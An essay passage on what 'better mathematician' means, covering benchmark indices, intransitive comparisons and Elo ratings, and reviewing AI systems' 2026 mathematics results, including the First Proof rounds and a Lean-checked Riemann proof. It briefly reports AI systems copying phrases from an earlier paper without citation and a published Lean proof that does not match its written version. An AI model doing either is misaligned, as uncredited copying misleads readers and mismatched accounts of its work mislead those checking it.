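The leftover differences can matter when two models are close. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the general index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra also set a record of 170 on an index that uses only mathematics benchmarks, but it scored 164 on the software engineering index, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Neither model leads on every index, although these gaps are small compared with the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

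According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, a mathematics index of 170 means that a model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general index of 170. It doesn't measure how the model compares with mathematicians. The difficulties in the index reflect what is hard for AI models, as Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) explains, and people may find different things hard.

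Even a separate index for mathematics combines several skills into one score. *MathAdv* (2026) compares models on questions that ask for an answer and theorems that need a formal proof in Lean. Most models do better at giving answers. Goedel-Prover, a system specialised for Lean, is strong at proving theorems but comparatively weak at answering questions in ordinary language, so someone who saw only its proofs would expect better answers than it gives.

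Both of those tasks are still close to problem-solving and proof technique. Conjecture is harder to test. Sivakumar, Borchert and colleagues (2025), in *Conjecturing*, write that evaluations of this ability are limited and often mix it with translating a problem into formal language or proving it. They built a separate test, but they use "conjecturing" to mean working out an answer or a bound before formalising a given problem. This is a much narrower skill than coming up with the Riemann hypothesis.

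Theory-building and exposition are harder still to test. A strong common factor among mathematics benchmarks could therefore show that models good at one kind of problem are good at other kinds, but not whether they can invent a useful definition or help anyone understand a proof.

### Predicting success and being better

An olympiad score helps predict good mathematics, but it isn't part of what makes the mathematics good. Suppose two mathematicians have done equally good work on every dimension, and one scored ten points more at the olympiad. If they were eighteen, we might reasonably expect more from the higher scorer, but if both are eighty and retired, it would be strange to call the higher scorer the better mathematician because of a contest sixty years ago.

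Likewise, a common factor might predict all five skills without being what "better mathematician" means. Someone who scores high on that factor could still be poor at explaining mathematics, and we wouldn't call her explanations good just because her score predicted they would be.

The defender can reply that prediction is enough for many decisions. A department choosing doctoral students can't wait forty years to see who builds the best theory. If olympiad scores improve its guesses, it should probably use them, along with other evidence. A company buying an AI model can use a general index to decide which models to try first. Neither has to settle what "better" means, and both would make worse decisions if they ignored a helpful score because it is incomplete.

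But a prediction that works for people may not work for machines. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the common factor in AI models. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability improves performance on everything. In a "contingent" world, developers improve many separate abilities at the same time because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look similar in either world.

Epoch AI found a second, weaker pattern in its data, which it sees as slight evidence for the contingent world, where developers have to work on each ability separately. Claude models tended to do well on tasks that involve using computers and less well on vision and advanced mathematics, which seemed to match Anthropic's priorities. In that world, a model could become excellent at proving theorems while its explanations hardly improve.

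People who do well at the olympiad also spend years reading, talking to teachers and explaining their ideas to friends, which may partly explain why their scores predict later research. A machine can get all 42 points without having done any of this, so its score is much weaker evidence that it can explain a proof or ask a good question.

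## How "better than" can run in a circle

Olympiad totals always put the contestants in order, because if A's total is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, then A's is higher than C's. But people often compare mathematicians two at a time without giving either a total, and these comparisons may not fit any order.

Suppose five professors vote on each pair of the three mathematicians with invented marks, A, B and C, and each professor cares only about a different dimension. A beats B by three votes to two because A is better at problem-solving, technique and theory-building. B beats C by three to two because B is better at problem-solving, technique and conjecture. But C beats A by three to two because C is better at conjecture, theory-building and exposition.

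The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in elections in 1785. Majority voting meets all of Arrow's conditions except transitivity. If the professors vote on two candidates first and then put the winner against the third, the candidate left out of the first vote gets the job, so the person who decides the order of the votes can choose the winner.

The cycle arises because majority rule ignores the size of each lead. B's six-mark lead over A in conjecture counts no more than A's two-mark lead in problem-solving. The professors could avoid the cycle by adding up the marks, but only if the marks share a unit.

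Cycles like this are fairly uncommon. If the rankings in the five columns were random and independent of each other, about 7 per cent of groups of three people would form one. Correlated skills would make cycles rarer.

### Cycles in a single skill

A cycle can arise even on a single dimension. Suppose we care only about speed, and each of three mathematicians is equally likely to solve a problem in any of the three numbers of days listed for them below.

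| | Possible solving times (days) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2, 4, 9 | 5 |
| Y | 1, 6, 8 | 5 |
| Z | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

A race between X and Y has nine equally likely outcomes. Y wins the three in which Y takes one day, and the two in which X takes nine days and Y takes six or eight. So Y is faster than X with probability 5/9. By the same method, Z is faster than Y with probability 5/9, and X is faster than Z with probability 5/9. Whichever of the three is chosen, one of the others is more likely to win a race against them.

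Other questions about speed don't produce a cycle. An institute that knows its deadline can rank X, Y and Z by their chance of meeting it. With a deadline of two days, X and Y each have a one in three chance of finishing, and Z has none. With seven days, Z is certain to finish, while X and Y each have a two in three chance. If all three start on the same problem together, X and Y each finish first with probability 10/27 and Z with probability 7/27.

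### Problems that rivals set for each other

Mathematicians in Renaissance Italy made their names by winning public duels, in which each competitor set problems for the other (Henniger and Poesia, 2026, *The Token Games*). *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) retells the best-known duel, held in 1535, from Fabio Toscano's history *The Secret Formula*. Antonio Maria Fior challenged Niccolò Tartaglia, and each left thirty problems with a notary. Whoever solved more of the other's problems within fifty days would win. Tartaglia quickly solved all thirty of Fior's problems, while Fior solved none of Tartaglia's.

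Fior had good reason to expect to win. His teacher, Scipione del Ferro, had taught him a secret method for equations such as x³ + 6x = 20, which has the solution x = 2, and every problem Fior set could be reduced to an equation of this kind. But Tartaglia said he discovered the method himself shortly before the deadline. The problems Tartaglia set were more varied, so Fior's single method didn't help him much.

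If Tartaglia had found the method a month later, he might have solved none of Fior's problems, though he would have been just as good at everything else. So the result depended heavily on which problems the two men chose. It doesn't show a cycle, because a cycle needs at least three people.

We can construct a circle by giving three people different specialities. Lena sets number theory problems and can solve number theory and algebra. Marco sets algebra problems and can solve algebra and geometry. Nina sets geometry problems and can solve geometry and number theory. Lena beats Marco because she can solve his algebra problems and he can't solve her number theory problems. Marco beats Nina and Nina beats Lena for the same reason. On an exam with the same number of problems from each field, all three would get the same mark.

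### What Elo ratings leave out

Chess organisations turn the results of games into a ranking with a system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. Each player i has a rating rᵢ, and the predicted chance that i beats j is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(rᵢ − rⱼ)/400)).

A player 400 points ahead has odds of 10 to 1, or a 91 per cent chance of winning. After each game, the winner gains points and the loser loses the same number, with bigger changes for more surprising results. If the largest possible change is 32 points, you gain 16 for beating an equal and about 3 for beating someone 400 points below you.

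If X, Y and Z race each other many times, each wins 5/9 of the races against one rival and 4/9 against the other. Each wins half of the races overall, so all three end up with equal ratings. The formula then predicts an even race for every pair, although one racer in each pair wins 5/9 of the time.

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, worked out when Elo ratings can reproduce the true probabilities. If someone wins with probability p, their odds are p/(1 − p). Under Elo's formula, the logarithm of the odds for i against j is the difference between their ratings multiplied by a constant. Now take three players and add up the log-odds of the first against the second, the second against the third and the third against the first. The ratings cancel, because

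(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + (r₃ − r₁) = 0.

The sum of the three log-odds is called the curl. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that Elo ratings can give exactly the right probabilities if and only if the curl is zero for every three players. Here Y beats X, X beats Z and Z beats Y, each with probability 5/9, or odds of 1.25. The curl is 3 × ln(1.25), or about 0.67, so no Elo ratings can give the right probabilities for all three races.

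They also showed how to split any table of log-odds into a transitive part, which comes from ratings, and a cyclic part, which the ratings leave out. A player's rating in this split is their average log-odds against everyone in the group, counting zero against themselves. Suppose the odds are 4 to 1 that P beats Q, 4 to 1 that Q beats R, and 2 to 1 that P beats R. With base-2 logarithms, P has log-odds of 2 against Q and 1 against R, so P's rating is (0 + 2 + 1)/3 = 1. Q's rating is 0 and R's is −1.

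| | True odds | Odds from ratings | Correction from the cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| P against Q | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 | doubles the odds |
| Q against R | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 | doubles the odds |
| P against R | 2 to 1 | 4 to 1 | halves the odds |

In the cyclic part, P beats Q, Q beats R and R beats P by the same amount. For X, Y and Z, the ratings are all zero, so only the cyclic part remains.

But P beats both Q and R, and Q beats R, so the three have a clear order and don't form a cycle, even though the curl isn't zero. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023) emphasise this difference in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*. Elo's formula requires log-odds to add up along a chain of players, which is a much stronger condition than transitivity.

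Elo ratings can get the order wrong even when there is no cycle. Suppose player A wins 60 per cent of games against B and 60 per cent against C, and B always beats C. A is the best of the three head to head. But if each pair plays equally often, B wins 70 per cent of their games and A only 60 per cent, so B gets the higher rating. Bertrand and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each player two numbers, one for strength and one for how consistently the player beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones.

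### Cycles in real games

Balduzzi and colleagues describe a real cycle among Go programs. One version of AlphaGo, which used a network that judges positions, won 70 per cent of its games against another version, which used a network that suggests moves. The second version beat a program called Zen every time, but Zen beat the first version in 60 per cent of their games. Elo ratings wrongly predicted that the second version would usually beat the first and that the first would usually beat Zen. When the researchers added two more numbers for each program to describe the cyclic part of the results, they correctly predicted the likely winner of every pairing.

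Establishing a cycle takes many games. If three players each play the others once, and every game is a coin toss, the results have a 25 per cent chance of forming a cycle. For X, Y and Z, the chance is only slightly higher, at about 26 per cent.

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) looked for cycles in nine games, using about 1,000 sampled computer players for each. It compares the typical game to a spinning top. Height represents overall strength, and width represents how much players of similar strength beat each other in cycles. The top is widest at middling strength and narrows towards the best players. One plausible reason is that middling players have different weaknesses for others to exploit, while the best players have few left.

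They also proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, a number with 302 digits. But the proof relies on artificial strategies designed to identify each other by their opening moves and then win or lose on purpose. The proof shows that enormous cycles are possible in Go, but it doesn't suggest that human players end up in them.

The evidence from human players mostly favours a single order. Bertrand and colleagues analysed 4.7 million online chess games between strong players and 1.7 million games of StarCraft II, a war strategy game. Among pairs of chess players who had played each other more than 80 times, they found a fully transitive order. The StarCraft II results were less transitive, even among pairs who had played each other more than 200 times.

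### AI models in duels and as judges

In 2026, both papers that retell the Renaissance duels used the same idea to compare AI models. In MathDuels, 19 models each wrote 30 mathematics problems and tried to solve everyone else's. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was the best solver, with a rating of 2268 against 2214 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Gemini wrote the hardest problems, with an author rating of 1624 against GPT-5.4's 1473. Xu and colleagues weighted the two roles equally, which put Gemini first overall by 1919 to 1870, although the margins of error overlap. GPT-5.4 would have come first if solving had counted for more than about 74 per cent of the overall rating.

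This is an ordinary disagreement about weights. The ratings couldn't have shown a cycle anyway, because the researchers' formula gives each solver one ability and each problem one difficulty. It is the same formula as the one behind Epoch AI's index, but with every slope set to 1.

The Token Games had 18 models fight 918 duels in which they took turns setting each other short programming puzzles, most of them mathematical. GPT-5.4 was best at both setting and solving puzzles, and models that did well at one usually did well at the other (rank correlation 0.81). Models also had specialities. For example, only Gemini 3.1 Pro set puzzles about lambda calculus, a formal language for describing functions.

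Henniger and Poesia found evidence that puzzles were hard for much the same reasons whoever faced them, which makes it less likely that specialities would produce a cycle like the one between Lena, Marco and Nina. They gave the puzzles to three models outside the duels and ranked the setters by how often these models failed their puzzles. The order was almost the same as when setters were ranked by how many opponents they had stumped, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Chance also affected close duels. When the researchers ran each pairing three times, each model won at least once in 17.6 per cent of pairings, so a cycle based on a few duels could easily be luck.

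Cycles appear when AI models judge each other's writing. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) asked two older OpenAI models to compare answers to a wide range of instructions, two answers at a time. GPT-4-Turbo's judgements of three answers were inconsistent with any ranking for 4.0 per cent of instructions when the models being judged differed clearly in quality, and for 8.5 per cent when they were close in quality. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figure was between 20.9 and 22.9 per cent, close to the 25 per cent that coin tosses would produce.

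This is partly because the order of the answers influenced both judges. More than 96 per cent of GPT-3.5-Turbo's sets of judgements changed in some way when the researchers swapped the answers. But GPT-4-Turbo sometimes judged in a circle even when the order made no difference, which suggests that it used different standards for different pairs.

These cycles almost disappeared in the overall results. When the researchers averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgements over all the instructions and both orders, they found no cycle among 20 models. Smaller inconsistencies still affected the rankings. When the researchers compared the models against one fixed opponent, the ranking depended on which opponent they chose, and only 20 per cent of models kept the same place with every opponent.

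### From games to mathematicians

Games are an imperfect guide to mathematics, because rock wins only if the opponent chose scissors, while a proof is right or wrong regardless of who else is working on the problem. If everyone works on the same list of problems, we can rank people by how many they solve, and that ranking can't contain a cycle. Cycles in mathematics therefore depend more on how we compare people, for example by majority vote or by duels.

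The narrowing near the top may not carry over to mathematics either. There may be only a few ways to play Go extremely well, but there seem to be very different ways to be a great mathematician, as Ramanujan and Grothendieck were. Czarnecki and colleagues found that the spinning-top pattern didn't fit a Blotto game, in which each player divides a fixed number of soldiers between several battlefields and whoever wins more battlefields wins the game. Comparing mathematicians by a majority of dimensions is very similar. If leading mathematicians have similar amounts of talent and time but spend them differently, cycles could be as common among them as among anyone else.

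The study of AI judges is probably closer to how people compare explanations. Readers have to judge an explanation's quality because they can't count it, and they may look for brevity in one pair and good examples in another. But the study tested only two judges, both much weaker than the models of 2026, and neither was asked to judge mathematicians.

### Can "better" itself run in a circle?

A circle of wins doesn't settle whether "better than" can run in a circle. John Broome argues in *Weighing Lives* (2004) that it can't, because being transitive is part of the meaning of comparatives such as "taller" and "better". On his view, someone who says that A is better than B, B is better than C and C is better than A has either made a mistake or changed the standard halfway.

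On this view, if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, at least one of them isn't a better mathematician than the person they beat. The natural conclusion about X, Y and Z is that none of them is a better solver than the others, although each will probably win a race against one of them.

Stuart Rachels, in *Counterexamples to the Transitivity of Better Than* (1998), argued that "better than" is not always transitive, and Larry Temkin took the same possibility seriously in *Rethinking the Good* (2012). Their best-known examples are about pain. A year of agony seems better than a hundred years of slightly milder pain. That seems better than ten thousand years of pain that is slightly milder still, and so on down to a mild headache that lasts for an unimaginably long time. If "better than" is transitive, the year of agony must be better than the headache, but many people think it is worse.

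We can make a similar argument about a series of mathematicians. The first has proved one extraordinarily deep theorem. The second has proved a thousand theorems that are each almost as deep. The third has proved a million that are slightly less deep again, and so on, until the last has solved an astronomical number of school exercises. Each mathematician seems better than the one before, but the last doesn't seem better than the first.

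Temkin explains such cycles by suggesting that what matters in a comparison may depend on which two things we are comparing. The number of theorems matters a lot when two people's theorems are about equally deep, but it may hardly matter when one person's are far deeper. If instead each mathematician has an amount of goodness that doesn't depend on the comparison, a cycle is impossible, because amounts can be ranked from least to greatest.

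A simple rule of Temkin's kind gives a cycle for A, B and C. Suppose a committee ignores gaps of one or two marks in problem-solving. It chooses the better problem-solver if the gap is larger, and the better expositor otherwise. A and B are two marks apart, so B beats A on exposition. B and C are also two marks apart, so C beats B on exposition. But A is four marks ahead of C, so A beats C on problem-solving. The psychologist Amos Tversky studied rules like this in 1969 and found that some people follow them.

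A majority of dimensions puts A above B, B above C and C above A, while the committee's rule puts B above A, C above B and A above C. The two rules disagree about every pair, so they can't both be right about who is the better mathematician. A cycle in a sensible-looking rule is therefore weak evidence of a cycle in "better than" itself. The committee's rule also has an obvious flaw, since it ignores two small gaps that add up to one it treats as important.

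The argument about theorems is harder to dismiss, because each step offers a large gain in number for a small loss in depth. Broome's supporters can say that one of the steps must fail, and that we can't find it because "better mathematician" is vague, just as we can't say which grain's removal stops a heap from being a heap. They can also say that our intuitions about very large numbers are unreliable. Both replies are reasonable, but the first implies that at some step, or somewhere in a blurred range of steps, proving a thousand times as many theorems of almost the same depth doesn't make someone a better mathematician.

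Giving up transitivity also creates a practical problem. Suppose a department thinks that C is better than A, B is better than C and A is better than B, and will pay a little to replace any mathematician with a better one. If it starts with A, it will pay to replace A with C, C with B, and B with A, which leaves it with the same mathematician and less money. It could avoid this by refusing the last swap, but then it would keep B while believing that A is better and affordable.

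## What AI systems did in mathematics in 2026, dimension by dimension

A machine that was better than every mathematician at every skill couldn't be part of a cycle, since nobody would beat it. The results of 2026 give some idea of how close AI systems are to this, but they reveal much more about some dimensions than others. Many of the most famous results come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell the systems and decide what to announce, so these results show what the models can do at their best but not how often they fail.

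### First Proof

Some mathematicians set up the First Proof project to test AI systems on research questions whose answers weren't yet public. For the first round, in February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten questions that had come up in their own research and kept the answers encrypted for a short time (*First Proof*, 2026). Howlett compared the questions to the small problems a mathematician might give a talented graduate student (*AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, 2026).

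When the organisers tried the questions on AI models, they got confident proofs of all ten, but only two were correct, and a nearly identical proof of one of those already existed. Outsiders could also try the questions, and OpenAI did so using models that received feedback from human experts. It thought six of its ten solutions had a high chance of being correct, but mathematicians soon pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six.

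In the second round, the organisers ran four systems themselves and allowed no human help. Ten researchers each supplied a problem they had solved but not published, and 30 mathematicians judged the answers. Castelvecchi (2026) reported in June, in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, that the best system solved six of the ten. A team at ETH Zurich built that system, which was a harness, a program that puts a question to one chatbot and has others check and improve the answer. Three problems were not solved by any of the systems. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, wasn't sure that these were harder than the rest, but she thought they tended to be further from anything in the existing literature. Several systems solved one of the other problems by adapting an earlier paper, and some solutions copied phrases from it line by line without citing it.

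The humans in the comparison behind Castelvecchi's headline were ten specialists who had each solved one problem from their own research and didn't have to attempt the other nine. A system that solves six of the ten does worse than the specialists together but could do better than any one of them, so the headline doesn't mean that any single person would have outperformed the AI systems.

The third round took place in October, with five systems and ten problems that had human solutions of at most 12 pages. Each system had 24 hours. About 30 referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, without knowing which system had written each answer. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, a harness that uses models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, solved nine problems, and GPT-6 Astra by itself solved seven. Every problem had a correct solution from at least one system.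 ProofCouncil cost $1,888 in total, more than fifty times Astra's $36.

This time a wrong answer could score below zero, while a blank scored zero. Siege, Anthropic's entry, left five problems blank and got three of the other five right, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). Leaving a problem blank can show some skill, because knowing when an argument doesn't work is part of good proof technique, but Siege still submitted two answers that didn't count as correct.

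By First Proof's count, ProofCouncil solved two more problems than in June, which implies that its earlier score was seven rather than the six Castelvecchi reported. Either way, the rise doesn't measure progress precisely. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), nine of whose authors helped develop one of the systems in the June round, advises against pooling the two rounds because the problems and the scoring both changed. The page limit also excluded anything as long as Szemerédi's proof. Still, few if any mathematicians could, in a day, solve nine research problems from fields as far apart as topology and statistics. First Proof is good evidence of breadth and speed in problem-solving, and it's more reliable than a company's announcement because the organisers ran the systems and published the failures. Anthropic and OpenAI helped pay for the June round, but Harvard FAS reports that their money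 came without conditions.

### Problems that nobody had solved

People had already solved every problem in First Proof, so even a perfect score wouldn't meet the test Kevin Buzzard proposed, which requires a computer to prove a theorem that no human can prove. The results on open problems come closer to meeting that test.

In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1946. He asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, and squashing the square until one diagonal is also one unit long gives five. Mathematicians believed that for large n the best arrangements had only slightly more such pairs than a grid. The model found an infinite family of arrangements that beat the known ones by a factor that grows like a fixed power of n. *The Month AI Conquered Math* (Alberto,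 2026) describes this as the first sign that something big was happening. In July, a mathematician at Anthropic announced that Claude Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which is about when one set of polynomials can undo another.

In early August OpenAI announced solutions to ten more open problems. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, called them "extraordinarily impressive". One of the two he singled out was the first construction of a non-sofic group, a kind of algebraic object that finite permutations can't approximate in a certain sense. He had gathered from talks that this was among the most important unsolved problems in group theory.

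The other extends a puzzle about parties. If every two guests are either friends or strangers, any party of six must include three mutual friends or three mutual strangers. With k kinds of relationship instead of two, it takes a larger party to guarantee three guests who are all related in the same way. OpenAI's model proved that the size needed eventually grows faster than 2ᵏ, 100ᵏ or any other fixed number to the power k. Gowers hadn't necessarily expected to see this solved in his lifetime.

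Gowers noticed that the models had settled almost all of their most famous problems by finding counterexamples. He pointed out that it's hard to say what counts as a counterexample, so this pattern may not show that they were better at one kind of problem-solving than another. For example, Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. In a purely formal sense, he found a counterexample to the claim that beyond any number there is an odd number that isn't such a sum, yet everybody would call his result a proof.

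OpenAI's next major claim, in early September, was a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. According to Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*, it took 88 hours. The Straits Times' *What AI means for the fate of mathematics* (2026) reports that thousands of AI agents worked on it together, mainly following an approach that two Spanish researchers had developed. Benjamin Antieau of Northwestern University expressed awe at the result but said mathematicians had been working on this programme for many years. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who were pursuing the same approach with AI, said they had come close to a solution first and questioned whether OpenAI had plagiarised their work. OpenAI denies this.

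The Navier–Stokes result is therefore much stronger evidence of skill at finishing a hard proof than of skill at finding a new approach. The 88 hours don't include the years people spent developing the programme. Human mathematicians also build on each other's ideas, though, and nobody thinks less of Deligne for using Grothendieck's theory.

In October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once, having chosen which to include. Counts differ, partly because some people count papers and others count results. CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'* (2026), a commentary by David Manderscheid of the University of Tennessee, gives 722 papers, and Understanding AI counts 706 significant results. Manderscheid thinks some would deserve a Fields Medal if they are correct, but he reports that OpenAI has already retracted some papers because of mistakes. On 12 November Buzzard wrote that nobody had yet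 run some basic checks on many of the Lean proofs. The number of papers is therefore an upper limit on what OpenAI's model proved.

More claims followed in late November. *The Machines Have Done Their Homework*, from The Random Archivist, lists a proof by Claude of a 1979 conjecture by Leslie Valiant about the difficulty of computing certain polynomials, nine new papers from OpenAI and six from Google. The source is a personal newsletter repeating the companies' claims, so it isn't good evidence that the results are right.

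### What the Lean community certified

The strongest evidence is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released on 20 November, because other people have checked it thoroughly. It is about 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that, according to Alpöge, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

Members of the communities around Lean and Mathlib, the library of definitions and theorems that Lean users share, spent the next day checking it. Torres matches their checks to four questions that Buzzard had published eight days earlier. First, does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis? If someone had quietly changed a definition, the theorem might be trivial. Second, does the code compile? Third, does it prove that statement and not a different one? Fourth, does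 it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

On 21 November the two communities certified that the statement and the proof were correct. Mint (2026) reports that they used several independent checkers, two of which come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect argument. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also compiled all 175,187 files. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), he found that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof doesn't assume the Riemann hypothesis as a hidden axiom. On 22 November some of his additional checks were still running, including a repeat check of the complete proof with Lean's own kernel, but *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that the completed ones showed no errors.

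The communities certified the Riemann hypothesis itself. Sutherland's checks also covered a generalisation to Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of Riemann's function that track, for example, the primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. Neither the certification nor the checks cover the broader families of functions for which mathematicians have made similar conjectures.

The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. This doesn't indicate doubt about the proof, because the institute won't consider paying the prize until at least two years after publication, and only if mathematicians generally accept the proof. The communities also left others to explain the new ideas. A certificate of correctness can't show who had those ideas.

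### How much Alpöge contributed

Alpöge's own four-page note is the main source on who did what. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) summarises his timeline. Serious work began on 6 October, and at first he and Claude tried to apply existing methods. On 15 November they combined several of them and made the crucial breakthrough, and a day later they had the generalised version.

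Alpöge says he set the direction of the research. He credits Claude with important ideas about how to combine the methods, and admits that he doesn't fully understand some of the methods from outside his own field. Mint quotes him as writing, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." He works for Anthropic, which benefits when people think highly of Claude, but he also had an obvious reason to claim more of the credit himself.

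If his account is accurate, the proof shows what a very good number theorist and Claude can do together, but not that Claude could have found it alone or with a less expert partner. menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* points out that the published documents don't describe a procedure that an ordinary subscriber could repeat. Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine report that Torres summarises. They are better evidence of what a machine can do by itself, but the problems are less famous and the results have been checked less thoroughly.

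It is still fair to say that Claude did something no mathematician had managed in 167 years of trying. Alpöge could have worked on the problem before Claude was available, and so could many others who knew more than he did about parts of the argument. Claude's contribution in those six weeks made the difference, and by Alpöge's account much of it was problem-solving and technique.

The translation of the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean also supports the case for technique, because such a translation has to fill in every step that human authors leave to the reader. In September, Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, noted that Anthropic had done this a week earlier and that it "hardly caused a stir".

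On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to identify problems in the argument. Mathematicians were still working through the draft, so the problems may turn out to be repairable, or not to be errors at all. If they are real, people using AI models found them within about eight hours, while Conrad had not reported them after months of reading.

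### Explaining the proofs

The systems did worst at exposition when people measured it. In the October round of First Proof, the referees gave a third of ProofCouncil's answers a negative average score for exposition, even though ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems. They thought only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers had adequate citations, compared with seven for ProofCouncil, which uses Astra as one of its models. A single score for each system would have hidden these weaknesses, because the same answers earned high marks for correctness.

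Terence Tao made a similar comparison on 20 November, when mathematicians announced three results obtained with the help of AI. In a blog post that Torres summarises, he ordered them by how "digested" they were, which is the exact reverse of their order by fame. The most digested was a readable proof that solutions to the Euler equations, a simplified version of Navier–Stokes, can break down. Next was Alpöge and Buckmaster's readable but incomplete proof of a similar result for Navier–Stokes, which Understanding AI describes as stronger than OpenAI's from September. The least digested was the Riemann proof, which existed only in Lean.

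Manderscheid explains that Tao uses "digestion" to mean absorbing a proof, simplifying it and putting it in context. This overlaps with exposition but also includes work that a mathematician does before explaining anything to others. The Riemann proof has had little digestion so far. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes Tao as saying, "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did." Thurston, who judged mathematicians by how much they help people understand, would presumably have rated the proof low until somebody explained it. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published a draft that explains the methods, and Alpöge wants to simplify the argument and make it readable.

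A readable proof can be misleading if a machine checked a different one. A pupil might simplify 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes. A calculator will confirm the answer, but that doesn't make crossing out digits a valid method. In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argued that the same thing can happen when an AI translates a written proof into Lean. Torres reports their finding that the Lean proof OpenAI published with its September Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written one. The theorem may well be true, since Lean accepted a proof of it, but a mathematician who studies the written proof to learn why has no guarantee that its argument works.

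These failures don't prove that the models can't explain mathematics. Computational Complexity observed that researchers had begun to use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form that people can follow. Alpöge chose to release code before anyone had produced a clear explanation, and a race between companies rewards such choices. The First Proof scores are harder to excuse, because the systems' developers knew that mathematicians would be reading the answers.

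The evidence about teaching points the other way. Richard Borcherds, a Fields medallist at Berkeley, thinks AI is more patient than he is and explains things better, according to Krone's *Fields-Medaillist gibt zu*. Both findings can be true, because a student learning a standard topic can keep asking until the answer makes sense, and the model can draw on thousands of existing explanations. With a new proof, the model has no earlier explanations to draw on, and readers can't always ask questions.

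One section of *Grant Sanderson*, Patel's July interview with the well-known maker of mathematical videos, is titled "Good writing requires theory of mind that AI still lacks". Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people know and think. An expositor who writes for strangers needs a lot of it, while a tutor can ask the student what was confusing. AI systems could therefore rank near the top among expositors for students and much lower among expositors for researchers.

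### Conjectures and theories

First Proof gives the systems questions that people have already framed, so it can't show whether the systems would have asked good ones themselves. The famous successes have the same limitation, because Riemann, Erdős and Valiant posed those problems long before any machine could attempt them.

Most mathematicians who have commented on AI's ability to create new mathematics think it is weak. In September, Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, one of the First Proof organisers, told AFP that AI was not yet making "the kind of leaps of creativity that really involve creating new mathematics", as The Straits Times reports. He added that AI companies might make this their next target. In February, he had said that the correct AI proofs he had seen had the flavour of 19th-century mathematics.

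Shing-Tung Yau, another Fields medallist, called Alpöge's proof a great contribution. But he thought that machines were far better at solving problems than at posing them, and that the ones they had produced so far weren't very important (HK01's *黎曼猜想迎突破 丘成桐稱震動全世界* reports his remarks).

Manderscheid's example is compressed sensing, the mathematics that lets an MRI scanner build an image from far fewer measurements than people had thought necessary. Its inventors had to notice that this might be possible before they could prove anything. He believes that the AI models of 2026 wouldn't have produced the right questions, but this is a guess that nobody has tested.

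A model's refutation of Erdős's unit distance conjecture is some evidence on the other side, because mathematicians generally believed the conjecture. Deciding that a widely believed conjecture might be false is part of the skill that B has and A lacks. However, the model may simply have tried both to prove and to disprove the conjecture, without first assessing which was more likely to work.

The Riemann proof could be much better evidence. Tao had expected any proof to need new mathematics or a new link between distant areas. His first impression is that this one draws on much of arithmetic geometry and the Langlands programme, a large set of conjectured links between number theory and other fields. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said it used most of the number theory of the last 50 years. If Claude found a new way to connect all this, it did something close to theory-building. But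 Understanding AI cautions that the proof is too long and rough for anyone to say yet whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere. Alpöge was also choosing the direction.

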